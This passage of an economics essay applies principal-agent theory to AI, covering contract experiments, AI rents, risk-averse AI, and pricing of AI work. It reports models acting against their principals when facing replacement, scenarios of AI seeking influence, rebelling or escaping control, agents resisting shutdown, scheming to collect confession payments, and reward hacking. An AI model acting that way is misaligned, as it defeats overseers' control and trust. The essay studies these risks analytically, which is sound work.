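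In *An experimental investigation of the ‘tenuous trade-off’ between risk and incentives*, Chowdhury and Karakostas (2020) had 360 students act as employers and employees. Instead of doing sums, employees chose an effort e from 5 to 10 and paid e² in experimental money. Each unit of effort earned the employer 50. Without noise, a rate of 20 was enough to make the maximum effort worthwhile. With noise, the formula gave a rate of 13.35, based on the students' risk aversion in a separate set of gambles.

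Employers did offer lower rates and higher fixed wages when there was noise, but the rate fell by about 13% rather than the predicted third. Employees worked less hard in the noisy version only because the rates were lower; noise itself had no effect on their effort. They also worked harder when the fixed wage was higher, which a purely selfish employee would have no reason to do.

Effort may have differed between the two experiments because agents in the 2019 experiment could protect their earnings by concentrating harder, while more effort in the 2020 experiment cost money immediately. That made it a poor way to avoid losing money. Noise can also damage goodwill. In an experiment by Jared Rubin and Roman Sheremeta, principals relied on agents to respond to a generous offer with good work. Random shocks made agents less likely to do what the contract specified, and lowered both the principals'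 earnings and the total gains.

### People who like risk and still want insurance

*Against the Odds!* (Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with no principal. For each of a series of contracts, 237 participants stated the lowest fixed payment that would make it as good as a certain €10. The software chose the best effort for them. One contract paid either €2.80 or €7.00 with equal probability, plus the fixed payment. The uncertain part averages €4.90, so someone indifferent to risk would ask for a fixed payment of €5.10, and someone who disliked risk would ask for more.

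The experiment tested whether participants would ask for more when the amount at stake grew but its average stayed the same. On average, they asked for more in every combination of odds and rates. In individual comparisons, they asked for more about 50% of the time, the same amount 31% of the time and less 20% of the time.

Participants who asked for less than the risk-neutral amount when the shock was small seemed to like risk. Surprisingly, they still asked for a higher payment 60% of the time when the shock was larger. Corgnet and colleagues explain this with rank-dependent utility, a theory in which people give unlikely outcomes more weight than their probability justifies.

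For example, suppose a man has $400, values money by its square root, and treats a 10% chance as if it were 15%. A gamble that wins $450 one time in ten and otherwise loses $50 breaks even on average, but it is worth about $11 to him. Doubling the stakes, to a win of $900 or a loss of $100, reduces its value to about $5. He still likes the gamble, but he'd want to be paid about $6 to take it instead of the smaller one. This pattern fitted 160 of the 237 participants better than the alternatives.

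The 60% figure may be too high because the experiment used each participant's answer for the smaller shock both to identify risk-lovers and as the baseline for the comparison. Someone who carelessly gave too low an answer would look like a risk-lover and would probably give a higher answer the next time. The average across all participants doesn't have this problem.

If people overweight small chances, an employer might profit by adding risk that would be wasteful in the standard model. González-Jiménez (2024) studies contracts that include a lottery for this purpose. A 10% chance of $100 costs the employer $10 on average, but a worker who treats 10% as 15% may value it at about $15.

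The laboratory evidence isn't unanimous. Thomas Dohmen, Arjan Non and Tom Stolp reported in 2021 that agents who faced noisy output did not ask for lower piece rates. The 2023 experiment measured only how much fixed pay people wanted to compensate them for risk. Only the experiments with principals tested whether an employer would respond by weakening the incentive.

### What a £10 experiment can show

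The students in Chowdhury and Karakostas's study earned an average of £9.60 for about 80 minutes, and the participants in the 2023 experiment earned about €18.50 over two online sessions. These sums are large enough to make people think about their answers but far too small to create the kind of risk the theory describes.

A person with $50,000 whose utility is the square root of wealth would pay about a hundredth of a cent to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $5, and about $2,100 to avoid one that wins or loses $20,000. Noise in laboratory experiments affects which contracts participants want. It would have almost no effect if they judged each gamble by how it changed their total wealth, so they must be judging small gambles more or less in isolation. Loss aversion and distorted probabilities are plausible explanations, but their effects may differ when a year's income is at stake.

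The experiments can therefore show that principals and agents tend to move in the predicted direction when only the noise changes, but not how large the effect would be in an ordinary job. They deliberately exclude delegation and the choice of occupation, which may be the strongest influences on real contracts. Those influences could easily mask a fall of 8% or 13% in the piece rate, so the laboratory results are compatible with Prendergast's survey.

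The Ugandan experiment had much higher stakes, since the tenants' harvests depended on it. Extra risk had little effect on how much they produced. But the experimenters set the crop shares, so the results don't show what share landlords and tenants would have agreed on for a riskier crop.

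## Is an AI system an agent in the theory's sense?

Everyone in these studies, from the windshield installers to the students, wanted money, and most presumably found effort tiring. Economists can assume both about people, but neither is obviously true of an AI system. How well the theory fits also depends on who the agent is, because delegating work to AI can involve three different relationships.

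### The company, the model in training and the deployed model

When a business buys AI services, the agent is the company that sells them. It privately decides which AI model to run and how much computing to use on each request. Computing costs it money, and it wants to be paid. The standard principal-agent model fits this relationship well, and charging by the token (a short piece of text) creates an ordinary incentive problem between two firms.

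The model is the candidate for the agent when a developer trains it and when a user gives it a task after deployment. In both cases, it is hard to find a counterpart for every part of the theory.

| Part of the theory | Company selling AI work | Model in training | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden action | which model it runs, how much computing it uses | how it reached an answer that scored well | any step the user doesn't check |
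| Cost of effort | its computing bill | none, unless the developer penalizes long answers | none of its own, since someone else pays for the computing |
| Attitude to risk | a firm's, often close to neutral | no clear counterpart | measurable in hypothetical choices |
| Outside option | other customers | none, since it can't decline | refusing, or at worst escaping human control |
| Payment it values | money | none, since reward changes the model instead | unclear |

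A deployed model takes hidden actions. It can skip a check and report that everything is fine, and a user who reads only the final answer won't know. A repairman skips a check because checking is a burden to him, but when a model checks its work, the company or the user pays for the extra tokens.

A model may still behave as if it were saving effort, for instance because its training rewarded short answers. The developer created that tendency and can try to train it away, whereas an employer has to compensate a worker for his effort.

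### Training is not a contract

A contract is an offer to someone who already has preferences. The agent in the worked example works hard because the bonus is worth the effort to him, and he would slack if the owner went back to a flat wage.

Training by reward, by contrast, gives the model nothing it can keep or spend. The developer has the model attempt a task many times and scores each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

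Suppose a coding model checks its work on 40% of attempts, and those attempts score better. After training on those scores, it might check on 90%, and it will probably keep doing so in deployment, where nobody scores it. Training changes how the model tends to work, whereas a bonus makes careful work worthwhile to the agent only while the bonus lasts.

The developer therefore avoids two of the theory's main costs. She has no participation constraint to satisfy, because the model can't decline to be trained, and she owes no risk premium. If the scores depend partly on luck, she needs more attempts to average it out, which uses more computing, but she doesn't have to compensate the model for bearing the risk. In the linear formula, this is the case r = 0.

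Without risk aversion, the trade-off between incentives and insurance disappears, but distortion is still a problem. Training on a score that rewards the wrong things still produces the wrong behavior, which is how reward hacking arises.

In their 2018 paper *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield instead compared a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behavior, to an incomplete contract, which doesn't cover every situation. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase in its path. A human worker with the same task would walk around the vase, because law and custom fill in what his contract leaves out. They concluded that AI systems need some way to fill such gaps themselves. Their comparison doesn't require the robot to dislike effort or want money, so it avoids most of the difficulties in the table.

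### Would AI agents earn rents?

The best-known argument about what agency theory implies for AI risk concerns rents. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable proxies, and some seek influence, until humans lose control. The economist Robin Hanson interpreted this as a prediction of enormous agency rents. He thought anyone who expected AI to differ radically from the agents in a large existing literature should have to argue for that view.

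Carlier and Davidson (2020) concluded in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that the literature provides little evidence either way. Christiano told them that his scenario didn't need unusually high rents. Ordinary rents would gradually make AI systems richer as a group, and the danger would come later, if they used that wealth to compete or fight with humans. He compared this to the rise of China, which in his view makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Agency models can estimate how much an agent earns, but they don't cover what the agent does with the money.

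In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai asked why imperfect monitoring should produce rents. In a standard model where the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the agent gets none. Carlier and Davidson then weakened their claim that agents will inevitably earn rents, saying instead that they could. They argued that only something close to perfect competition between agents would eliminate rents.

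In the limited-liability model, an agent earns a rent when his pay can't fall below a floor and his alternatives are poor. An AI system that owns nothing can't pay a fine, so it would be in this position if it valued pay. Competition might not remove the rent, because an agent who offered to work for less might shirk, as in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model.

Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, in which a powerful AI system takes a catastrophic action that its designers never thought of. Most agency models assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, which rules this scenario out. The economist Daniel Garrett told them it would be easy to write a model without that assumption. A principal might reward an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, unaware that one way to do it would kill everyone. He suggested that economists pay little attention to such models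 because their conclusions follow immediately from their assumptions.

Carroll's model of linear contracts includes actions that the principal doesn't know about, but the worst outcome in the model is that the agent produces nothing. His guarantee therefore doesn't protect her against an action that causes a disaster.

Carlier and Davidson had other doubts. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent, and they noted that most models assume a court can enforce the contract. They expected people to stop using AI systems if contracts with those systems proved unenforceable, but a commenter objected that people might not notice in time, or might find the systems too useful to give up. Carlier and Davidson also suggested that computing power could replace money as wages, since AI systems need it to run. That would work only if a system wanted more computing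 power for its own purposes.

Hanson replied that people can call any theory's models limited and sensitive to their assumptions. This is a fair answer to the general complaint but less convincing on the specific points, because a model that assumes the principal knows every possible action can't be evidence that she does.

Another commenter suggested that the "contract" is best understood as the developer's choice of what the AI system is motivated to do. Carlier and Davidson answered that an agency model would put motivations in the agent's utility function. If so, a developer can try to choose her agent's preferences, though far less precisely than she would like, while an employer has to take a worker's preferences as they are.

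### When models delegate to other models

Many AI products now use a supervising model that splits a job into parts and hands them to other models. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that the supervisor is a principal. It doesn't see everything its sub-agents have read, can't interpret their weights, and usually doesn't see their reasoning. Some of this is hidden information rather than hidden action, but how a sub-agent does its part of the job is a hidden action in the usual sense.

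The theory also requires the two sides to have conflicting goals. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models acted against the people they worked for after learning they were about to be replaced. If sub-agents have no conflicting goals and report truthfully, hidden steps do no harm in this framework.

In one example of how incentives can help, a gold miner works hard once the owner offers him a bonus for a rich find. The bonus works because the miner wants the money. A supervising model would have to find something its sub-agent wants, so the theory's description of the problem applies to AI more easily than its remedy does.

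*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) is more optimistic. It recommends paying for performance and treating AI as a rational, strategic player with its own incentives, on the grounds that this description will become more accurate as the systems improve. This is sensible advice for dealing with AI companies, but the argument is weaker for the models themselves, because greater ability doesn't by itself make a model dislike effort or give it a use for money.

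Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, also uses agency theory, along with the law of agency, to identify problems such as how much discretion an AI agent should have and to whom it is loyal. But he doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and that operate at unprecedented speed and scale. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents visible and to establish liability for what they do.

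### Do language models follow incentives?

Researchers have been testing for several years whether an AI system is an agent in the theory's sense. In 2023, for example, Phelps and Ranson ran principal-agent games with language models. More recent tests use much more capable models.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) presents a game in which each of two players must choose between options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other player can find out which one. A player who looks this up loses k points and gives up an easy question worth 0.35 points.

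In the most controlled version, a script played the partner, so that a lookup guaranteed a team success worth 1 point. The model being tested received a share α of that point. A model that cared only about its own score would therefore look up the hazard only if

α > 0.35 + k.

If a lookup costs 0.1 points, for instance, the model's share has to exceed 0.45.

Malenfant tested five models on 3,015 decisions each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched to looking up the hazard at almost exactly the share the formula predicts, with an average error of 0.013. It never looked up the hazard when its share was 0.05 below the threshold, and always did when its share was 0.05 above. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also switched close to the predicted points, with average errors of 0.024 and 0.030.

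But Opus 4.8 also looked up the hazard in 46.3% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own score, and Anthropic's Fable 5 did so in 97.9%. Both models could always identify which option would give them the higher score. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first.

Fable 5 was less generous in the full game, where its partner was another model. It looked up the hazard 55.6% of the time when doing so carried no penalty, but only 5.6% of the time when there was a 0.15-point penalty. Its behavior with a scripted partner would have predicted this poorly.

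The points in this game were numbers in a prompt, and the models received nothing. A model that maximized its score was pursuing an objective the experimenter had given it, whereas the agent in the theory has his own interests and pursues them even against the principal's wishes. The results show that some models can simulate such an agent very accurately, which matters to anyone who builds a system of models and gives each one its own objective. They don't show whether the models have private interests outside the game.

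In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested whether models work better when their prompts describe incentives. Su ran 60 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or answering questions from documents, once under each of four conditions. In two of the conditions, the prompt told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. With ordinary resources, the model succeeded on 54 of the 60 tasks under a neutral prompt and 52 under the bonus prompt, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62).

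In the other two conditions, Su gave the tasks more resources, and the models succeeded on all 60 under either prompt. The improvement under the neutral prompt came entirely from the 15 scheduling tasks, the hardest group, where the success rate rose from 0.60 to 1.00. Across all the tasks, the cost was 4.8 times as high.

That improvement came from resources, not motivation. The scheduling tasks went to a different, more expensive model, with a thinking budget of 3,000 tokens instead of 1,200, an outside check on the answer and a second attempt after a failure. These all changed at once, so the experiment can't show which change helped. Su argues that resources can act as an incentive if an agent earns them through its past performance. Here they depended only on the value of the task, so they weren't an incentive.

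The finding about the bonus prompt is also limited. The models succeeded on every task outside the scheduling group in all four conditions, so the prompt could visibly improve results on only 15 tasks. The bonus also wasn't real, and Su concedes that "we cannot pay a language model". The experiment is evidence against trying to motivate models with talk of bonuses, but it doesn't show how a model would respond to a payment that it valued and expected to receive.

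### Do AI systems dislike risk?

The insurance half of the theory applies only if the agent would accept lower average pay in exchange for certainty. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* by offering language models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens of game currency and a sure amount between 5 and 15.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the gamble and about 7.6 guaranteed tokens, which makes it clearly risk-averse. The figure was about 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and about 9.5 for GPT-5.6, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as neutral. Most of the newest models seemed to calculate each option's average payoff and choose the higher, almost regardless of the prize, and a principal would not have to pay such an agent a risk premium.

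Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and its answers varied more when researchers repeated the question. The standard deviation of its indifference point was 0.31 tokens, compared with at most 0.034 for three rival models. The paper describes this as greater stability, but a larger spread means less stability. Opus 5.5 was even more risk-averse and often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to hypothetical lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

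Developers can also try to train a model to have a particular attitude to risk. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as if such a description were always in their prompt. They targeted the exponential utility from Holmström and Milgrom's linear model, with r = 0.01 per dollar.

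An agent with this utility values a coin toss for $100 or nothing at about $38. It values a toss for $1,000 or nothing at only about $69, because extra money beyond a few hundred dollars is worth almost nothing to it. An employer who paid it with the second toss would spend $500 on average, when the agent would accept a certain $70 instead. The insurance half of the theory would therefore matter a great deal for such an agent.

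Character training worked better on some models than on others. Dhoot and colleagues compared their character-trained models with models trained directly on the benchmark's questions, testing both after changing the format of the questions. The best character-trained versions of two Qwen models chose the target option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the versions trained on the benchmark. Character training did not have this advantage on two Gemma models. It also had the unintended effect of increasing all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

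Developers can train only on small gambles, so it matters whether the risk aversion a model learns carries over to large ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports that after such training, a small Qwen model chose the safe option at astronomically high stakes about 65% of the time, up from 2.45%.

### Paying an AI system not to rebel

In the standard theory, a principal is better off with a risk-neutral agent, because she doesn't have to pay him a risk premium. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, argue that developers should instead want risk-averse AI systems because of the agent's outside option. An AI system with goals of its own might try to escape human control and seize resources, and the attempt might fail. The value of that gamble to the AI is Ū in the participation constraint, and risk aversion makes the gamble less attractive.

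Suppose the system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. If it is risk-neutral, humans would have to offer it more than half of everything it could seize. Now suppose its utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). This never exceeds 1, however large w becomes, so the rebellion is worth at most 0.5. If the system thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise to pay x dollars, the promise is worth

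0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)),

which exceeds 0.5 if x is $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day. If the system thought there was a 90% chance of being paid, about $81 in total would be enough.

A system 10,000 times less averse to risk would need about $3.94 million, which Thornley and MacAskill think could still be worth paying if the system were very capable. Too much risk aversion would also be a problem, because the system might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to waiting for a larger payment that might never come.

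No payment is large enough unless the system thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win a rebellion. The proposal therefore can't restrain a system that is almost certain of winning, as Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge. They hope earlier, weaker systems will accept deals and help make later ones safe.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) relies on punishment instead of pay. It describes a system that wants zinc to make paperclips and can either buy the zinc or steal it. If humans can credibly threaten to punish theft, the system buys it. This argument has the same limit, because it works only while humans are strong enough to carry out the punishment.

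It is also unclear whom to pay, because a company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and one copy might not value money that goes to another. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying every copy, which would be cheap at 10 cents a day. Another difficulty is that a model that keeps no memory between jobs has no future earnings to lose. Su proposes giving long-lived agents a lasting record, and budgets and permissions that they can forfeit. But Su also warns that an agent that values its continued operation has a reason to resist being shut down.

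There is little direct evidence on how AI systems respond to payment. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) describes a test by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. They let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But the offer of money changed its behavior no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish, so the test doesn't show that payment had any effect.

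A model also has good reason to doubt such offers, because researchers often test models in invented situations without telling them. Transformer reports a proposal for AI companies to reserve an "honest" label for real situations and to compensate models they have deceived in safety tests. It also points out a risk in paying models to confess. If a developer offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence that a model has schemed, a model could earn the money by scheming and keeping the evidence.

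## How should a buyer pay for AI work whose effort is hidden?

When a buyer pays a company for AI work, the company is the agent, so the doubts about paying the model itself don't arise. *Teaming Up with AI* acknowledges that its profit-maximizing AI agents partly stand in for their providers. The company's effort is the computing it pays for, and the buyer sees only the answer.

### What payment per token rewards

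Sellers most often charge a fixed price for each token the model produces, usually a short word or part of a word.

Suppose a buyer asks 1,000 questions that each need a 1,000-token answer, and pays $10 per million tokens. The seller pays $4 per million tokens to run its strong model and $1 to run its weak one.

| What the seller does | Tokens billed | Buyer pays | Seller's cost | Seller's profit |
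|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, no padding | 1 million | $10 | $4 | $6 |
| Strong model, answers twice as long | 2 million | $20 | $8 | $12 |
| Weak model, no padding | 1 million | $10 | $1 | $9 |
| Weak model, answers twice as long | 2 million | $20 | $2 | $18 |

The honest choice is the least profitable because the buyer pays the same whatever the quality of the answers. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) list both temptations, along with "overthinking" simple problems. They cite a 2026 position paper by Yuheng Bu and Yueyuan Ma, who argue that token pricing gives sellers too little reason to supply hidden effort.

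Buyers would struggle to catch a seller doing this. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) cites Sun and colleagues, who point out that users can see the bill but not the tokens it covers. It also cites Cai and colleagues, who examined many ways to detect a substituted model and concluded that it is hard to do from the answers alone. They suggested requiring sellers to release statistical data, or using hardware that can verify which model ran.

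A flat price per answer would remove the reward for padding. But the seller would then keep whatever it saved on computing, so it would have even more reason to use the weak model. The repairman's flat wage has the same weakness.

### Paying for a measured score

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes paying for quality. The buyer announces a payment for each score an answer might get from an automatic evaluator. The seller picks a model, the model answers and the evaluator scores the answer. Payments can't be negative, and the buyer wants the seller to use its best model.

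Suppose the job is to write code that either passes a set of tests or fails, and the seller has three models.

| Model | Cost per answer | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 cent | 40% |
| Medium | 2 cents | 50% |
| Large | 6 cents | 60% |

The large model costs 4 cents more than the medium one and passes 10 percentage points more often, so the seller will use it only if the buyer pays at least 4/0.1 = 40 cents per pass. At that price, the buyer pays an average of 24 cents for an answer that costs 6 cents to produce. The seller keeps the other 18 cents, which is the kind of rent that arises when pay has a minimum.

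Buyers rarely know a seller's costs. Suppose this buyer knows only that the large model costs at most 5 cents more than the cheapest one. The medium model might then cost as little as the small one, so the buyer has to offer 5/0.1 = 50 cents. Saig and colleagues call this a cost-robust contract, because it works for any costs within the bound.

They prove that the best cost-robust contract is a statistical test multiplied by a sum of money. The test tries to tell the large model's answers from those of the cheaper models. It makes a false positive (FP) when a cheaper model's answer passes and a false negative (FN) when the large model's answer fails. TP is the chance that the large model's answer passes, and b is the bound on the cost difference. The smallest possible maximum payment is

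b/(1 − FP − FN),

and the smallest possible average payment is

b/(1 − FP/TP),

with the test chosen in each case to make the payment as small as possible against the cheaper model that is hardest to tell apart. In the example, FP is 0.5, FN is 0.4 and TP is 0.6, which gives a maximum of 50 cents and an average of 30 cents. FP/TP is the likelihood ratio from the payment rule, so the buyer again pays most when the evidence is weakest.

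If a higher score is always stronger evidence of a better model, the contract with the smallest maximum payment pays the full amount for every score at or above a threshold and nothing below it. The contract with the smallest average payment pays only for the top score.

Saig and colleagues used the published results of Llama 2 and CodeLlama models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights to calculate contracts for AI work whose effort is hidden. On two sets of programming problems, a buyer who didn't know the seller's costs had to pay about 15% more. The payment was larger for the easier set, because the small models did nearly as well on it as the large one.

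They also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions on which GPT-4 had scored each model's answers from 1 to 10. They estimated that electricity for the largest model cost $0.64 per million tokens. Among contracts in which pay never fell as the score rose, the cheapest paid $4.19 on average when costs were known and $4.82 when they were not. These figures imply that the middle model reached the scores that triggered payment about 90% as often as the largest, so most of the pay was rent. Electricity is only part of the cost of running a model, but if the other costs rise in proportion, so does the pay.

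Minimizing the maximum payment instead gave a three-level contract that paid nothing for the worst score, a base amount for most others and extra for the best. With unknown costs, the maximum payment rose from $6.16 to $6.63, an increase of about 8%, although the paper gives 1.7%.

Dropping the rule that pay can't fall as the score rises cut the average payment to $0.86. But under that contract the buyer must in rare cases pay $73.40, and it would be hard to explain to a seller why a better answer sometimes earns less.

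### Sharing the value of the answer

In these contracts the seller chooses only a model. Sreenivas and Larson also let it choose how many tokens to spend. The quality of an answer that uses x tokens is

q = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest quality the model can reach and k sets how quickly it gets there. If k is 0.001, the first 1,000 tokens reach 63% of M and the next 1,000 add only another 23%. One point of quality is worth one unit of money to the buyer, and each token costs the seller c. The seller gets a share α of the quality and the buyer keeps the rest.

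The seller adds tokens until the last one earns only what it costs:

αMk e^(−kx) = c.

The first token is the most productive, adding about Mk to quality. The seller therefore uses no tokens at all unless its share is above

τ = c/(Mk).

Above that share, quality is M(1 − τ/α), so the buyer keeps

(1 − α) × M(1 − τ/α) = M(1 + τ − α − τ/α).

Raising the share α slightly costs the buyer M and gains the buyer Mτ/α², both per unit of α. The loss and gain are equal when α = √τ, which leaves the buyer with M(1 − √τ)². Carroll's guarantee for a principal who knows only one of the agent's actions has the same form, with M as the output and c/k as the cost.

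The table takes M = 100, k = 0.001 and c = 0.004, so that τ = 0.04.

| Seller's share | Tokens | Quality | Buyer's payoff | Seller's profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 916 | 60 | 54 | 2.3 | 56.3 |
| 0.2 | 1,609 | 80 | 64 | 9.6 | 73.6 |
| 0.4 | 2,303 | 90 | 54 | 26.8 | 80.8 |
| 1 | 3,219 | 96 | 0 | 83.1 | 83.1 |

The buyer's best share is √0.04 = 0.2. A buyer that could see and control the computing would ask for twice as many tokens and keep the whole first-best surplus of 83.1. Hidden effort therefore lowers the buyer's surplus by 19.1. Half of this goes to the seller as rent, and the other half is lost because the seller stops too early. The split is even only because of the particular curve, as Sreenivas and Larson point out.

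The seller is risk-neutral, so none of this loss is a risk premium, and the buyer could get the first-best outcome by selling the project to the seller for an upfront fee of 83.1. Sreenivas and Larson rule this out by assuming that money flows only from buyer to seller.

That assumption suits a poor worker better than a large AI company, which could afford to pay for its failures. In the coding example, the seller could accept 22 cents for each pass and pay 18 cents for each failure. It would still prefer the large model, and its average pay would be 6 cents, exactly its cost. One obstacle is that the buyer would then profit from claiming that good code had failed, so the contract needs a test that both sides can check.

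### When the seller switches models

Suppose the seller also has a weaker model with M = 70 and τ = 0.01. At a share of 0.2, the weaker model earns the seller 11.2 and the stronger one only 9.6, so the seller uses the weaker one without telling the buyer. A larger share makes quality worth more to the seller, and at about 0.3 the stronger model becomes more profitable.

The buyer has two sensible offers. It can pay a share of 0.1, the best share for the weaker model, and keep 56.7, or it can pay 0.3, get the stronger model and keep about 60.7. If it could specify the model, it would pay 0.2 and keep 64. The seller's hidden choice of model therefore costs the buyer a further 3.3 or so, even though the seller uses the stronger one.

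The seller doesn't always switch models. If the stronger model also has the lower τ, the seller uses it at any share that makes working worthwhile. If the weaker model would create more surplus even in the first-best, no share below 1 makes the seller switch. With three or more models, the seller may skip one in the middle.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted the quality curve to six small open models on two benchmarks, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects). To get a close fit, they had to add a "burn-in", the number of tokens a model uses before it gets anything right. The burn-in ranged from 134 tokens for the smallest Llama model to about 1,000 for two DeepSeek reasoning models on MATH.

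They then had a learning algorithm play the seller. In each of 2,000 rounds, it received a random share, chose a model and a token budget, and saw how many of 16 questions the model got right. In the ten pairings where the theory predicted a switch, the learned switching point was within about 16% of the prediction. For the two Llama models on MATH, for example, the predicted switching point was a share of 0.37 and the learned one was 0.41. In the other four pairings, the algorithm correctly settled on one model throughout. A second algorithm played the buyer against a trained seller and learned a share close to the theoretical best.

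These results show that a seller can find its best response by trial and error, but they don't show how often sellers would switch at real prices. Sreenivas and Larson set the token costs themselves, and for most pairings chose costs that would produce a switch. They also gave the algorithm α and ln(α) as inputs, both of which appear in the theoretical profit formula. A simpler algorithm showed similar trends but took longer to learn.

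Three larger language models did worse in the seller's role. They used the stronger model more often as the share rose, but two of them used it too often at low shares, and all three bought too few tokens. Their objective, like that of Malenfant's models, came from a prompt.

### Paying to check the work

Running a test on code costs little, but checking a legal memo may take a lawyer an hour. If every check costs the same, that cost doesn't change the buyer's best share in Sreenivas and Larson's model, only whether to buy at all. In the example with one model, buying is worthwhile if a check costs less than 64.

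The buyer can save money by checking only some answers. In a 2026 paper by Saig and colleagues, the buyer gets a cheap first signal and then decides whether to pay for a closer look, much as the organizations Holmström describes investigate mainly when results are bad.

A test of this used data from AlpacaEval, in which evaluators compare a model's answer with a reference answer. The seller could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The cheap signal was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters, and the costly one was a human comparison. The buyer valued an answer that beat the reference at $2. Under the best contract, the buyer paid 3 cents for a long answer without checking it, sent short answers for comparison, and paid 47 cents for those that won. The seller then used GPT-4o, and the buyer kept $1.00 on average, 14% more than under the best contract that didn't adapt to the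 first signal.

The length signal helps because GPT-4o mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o. A real seller could tell the cheaper model to be brief, so I expect a contract based on length would stop working soon after sellers learned about it.

A second experiment used coding tasks from SWE-bench. The buyer first saw the results of two tests and could then pay to run eight more. When the extra tests were cheap, the buyer ran them if both of the first tests passed. When they cost more, the buyer ran them if both failed, and when they were expensive, the buyer never ran them.

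Checking costs can use up the whole gain from trade. Suppose good work is worth $2 and costs the seller $1, the buyer has no cheap signal, and a check also costs $1. The buyer has to pay $2 for the work and the check, so it gains nothing.

The buyer can spend less on checking by checking answers at random. If it checks one answer in a hundred and pays $100 when it finds good work, the seller still expects $1 per answer, and checking costs only a cent per answer. Checking one in a million and paying $1 million costs even less. The buyer can always save more by checking less often and paying more, so there is no best contract. Like Mirrlees's rare penalty, this scheme relies on payments that nobody would believe. Saig and colleagues show that a best contract does exist if the buyer can't commit to how often it will check, or if a check can only reduce what the seller gets.

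### Customers who can leave

A buyer that can't reward quality directly can still stop buying. Su mentions work by Velasevic and colleagues on contracts for services that users can end at any time based on the performance they have seen.

The logic resembles Shapiro and Stiglitz's account of dismissal. Suppose a seller earns $2,000 a month from a customer if it uses its strong model, and could save another $3,000 a month by using a weak one. Each month it cheats, the customer has a 20% chance of noticing and leaving for good. At an interest rate of 1% a month, the customer is worth $200,000 to the seller, so a month of cheating gains it $3,000 but costs it $40,000 on average. If the honest profit were only $100 a month, the customer would be worth $10,000, and the seller would cheat because the average loss of $2,000 would be less than the $3,000 it saved.

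The threat of leaving therefore also works through rent, since a customer who has bargained the price down to cost has no profit to take away. The customer must also notice substitution, and if that is as hard as Cai and colleagues found, the chance of noticing it may be far below 20%. Su proves a related result for a long-lived AI agent. If the principal checks its work more reliably or pays larger bonuses, the agent can care less about the future and still keep working hard.

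### What counts as a result

All these contracts need a measure of quality that both sides accept. Code that has to pass tests comes closest to having one. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, charges for each request that its AI agents resolve. *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice*, an article on a pricing blog, argues that agreeing on what counts as a resolution and what evidence proves it is much harder than naming the outcome. For example, a customer who gives up and closes the chat may look just like one who got help.

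Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *AI Agents and Consulting Service Pricing*, expect consultants' internal use of AI to leave clients knowing less about the work they are paying for, at least at first. Once AI agents are part of a client's own operations, the agents' results could become easier to measure, which would make paying for outcomes more practical.

Sreenivas and Larson also assume that both sides know what the task is worth. The seller doesn't really need to know this if the contract states a price in dollars per point of quality, but the buyer does, because the best share depends on it. If the task in the example were worth four times as much, τ would fall to 0.01 and the best share to 0.1. The buyer also has to know the model's quality curve and costs, or buy enough similar tasks to learn a good share by experiment. Sreenivas and Larson treat every point of accuracy as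 equally valuable, although the step from 95% to 100% may matter far more to a hospital than the step from 40% to 45%.

### Who bears the risk

A seller with many customers can come close to the risk neutrality these models assume. If it delivers 10,000 pieces of code, each with an independent 60% chance of passing, and is paid 50 cents for each one that passes, it earns $3,000 on average. Its earnings will usually be within $50 of that, so insurance would be worth very little to it.

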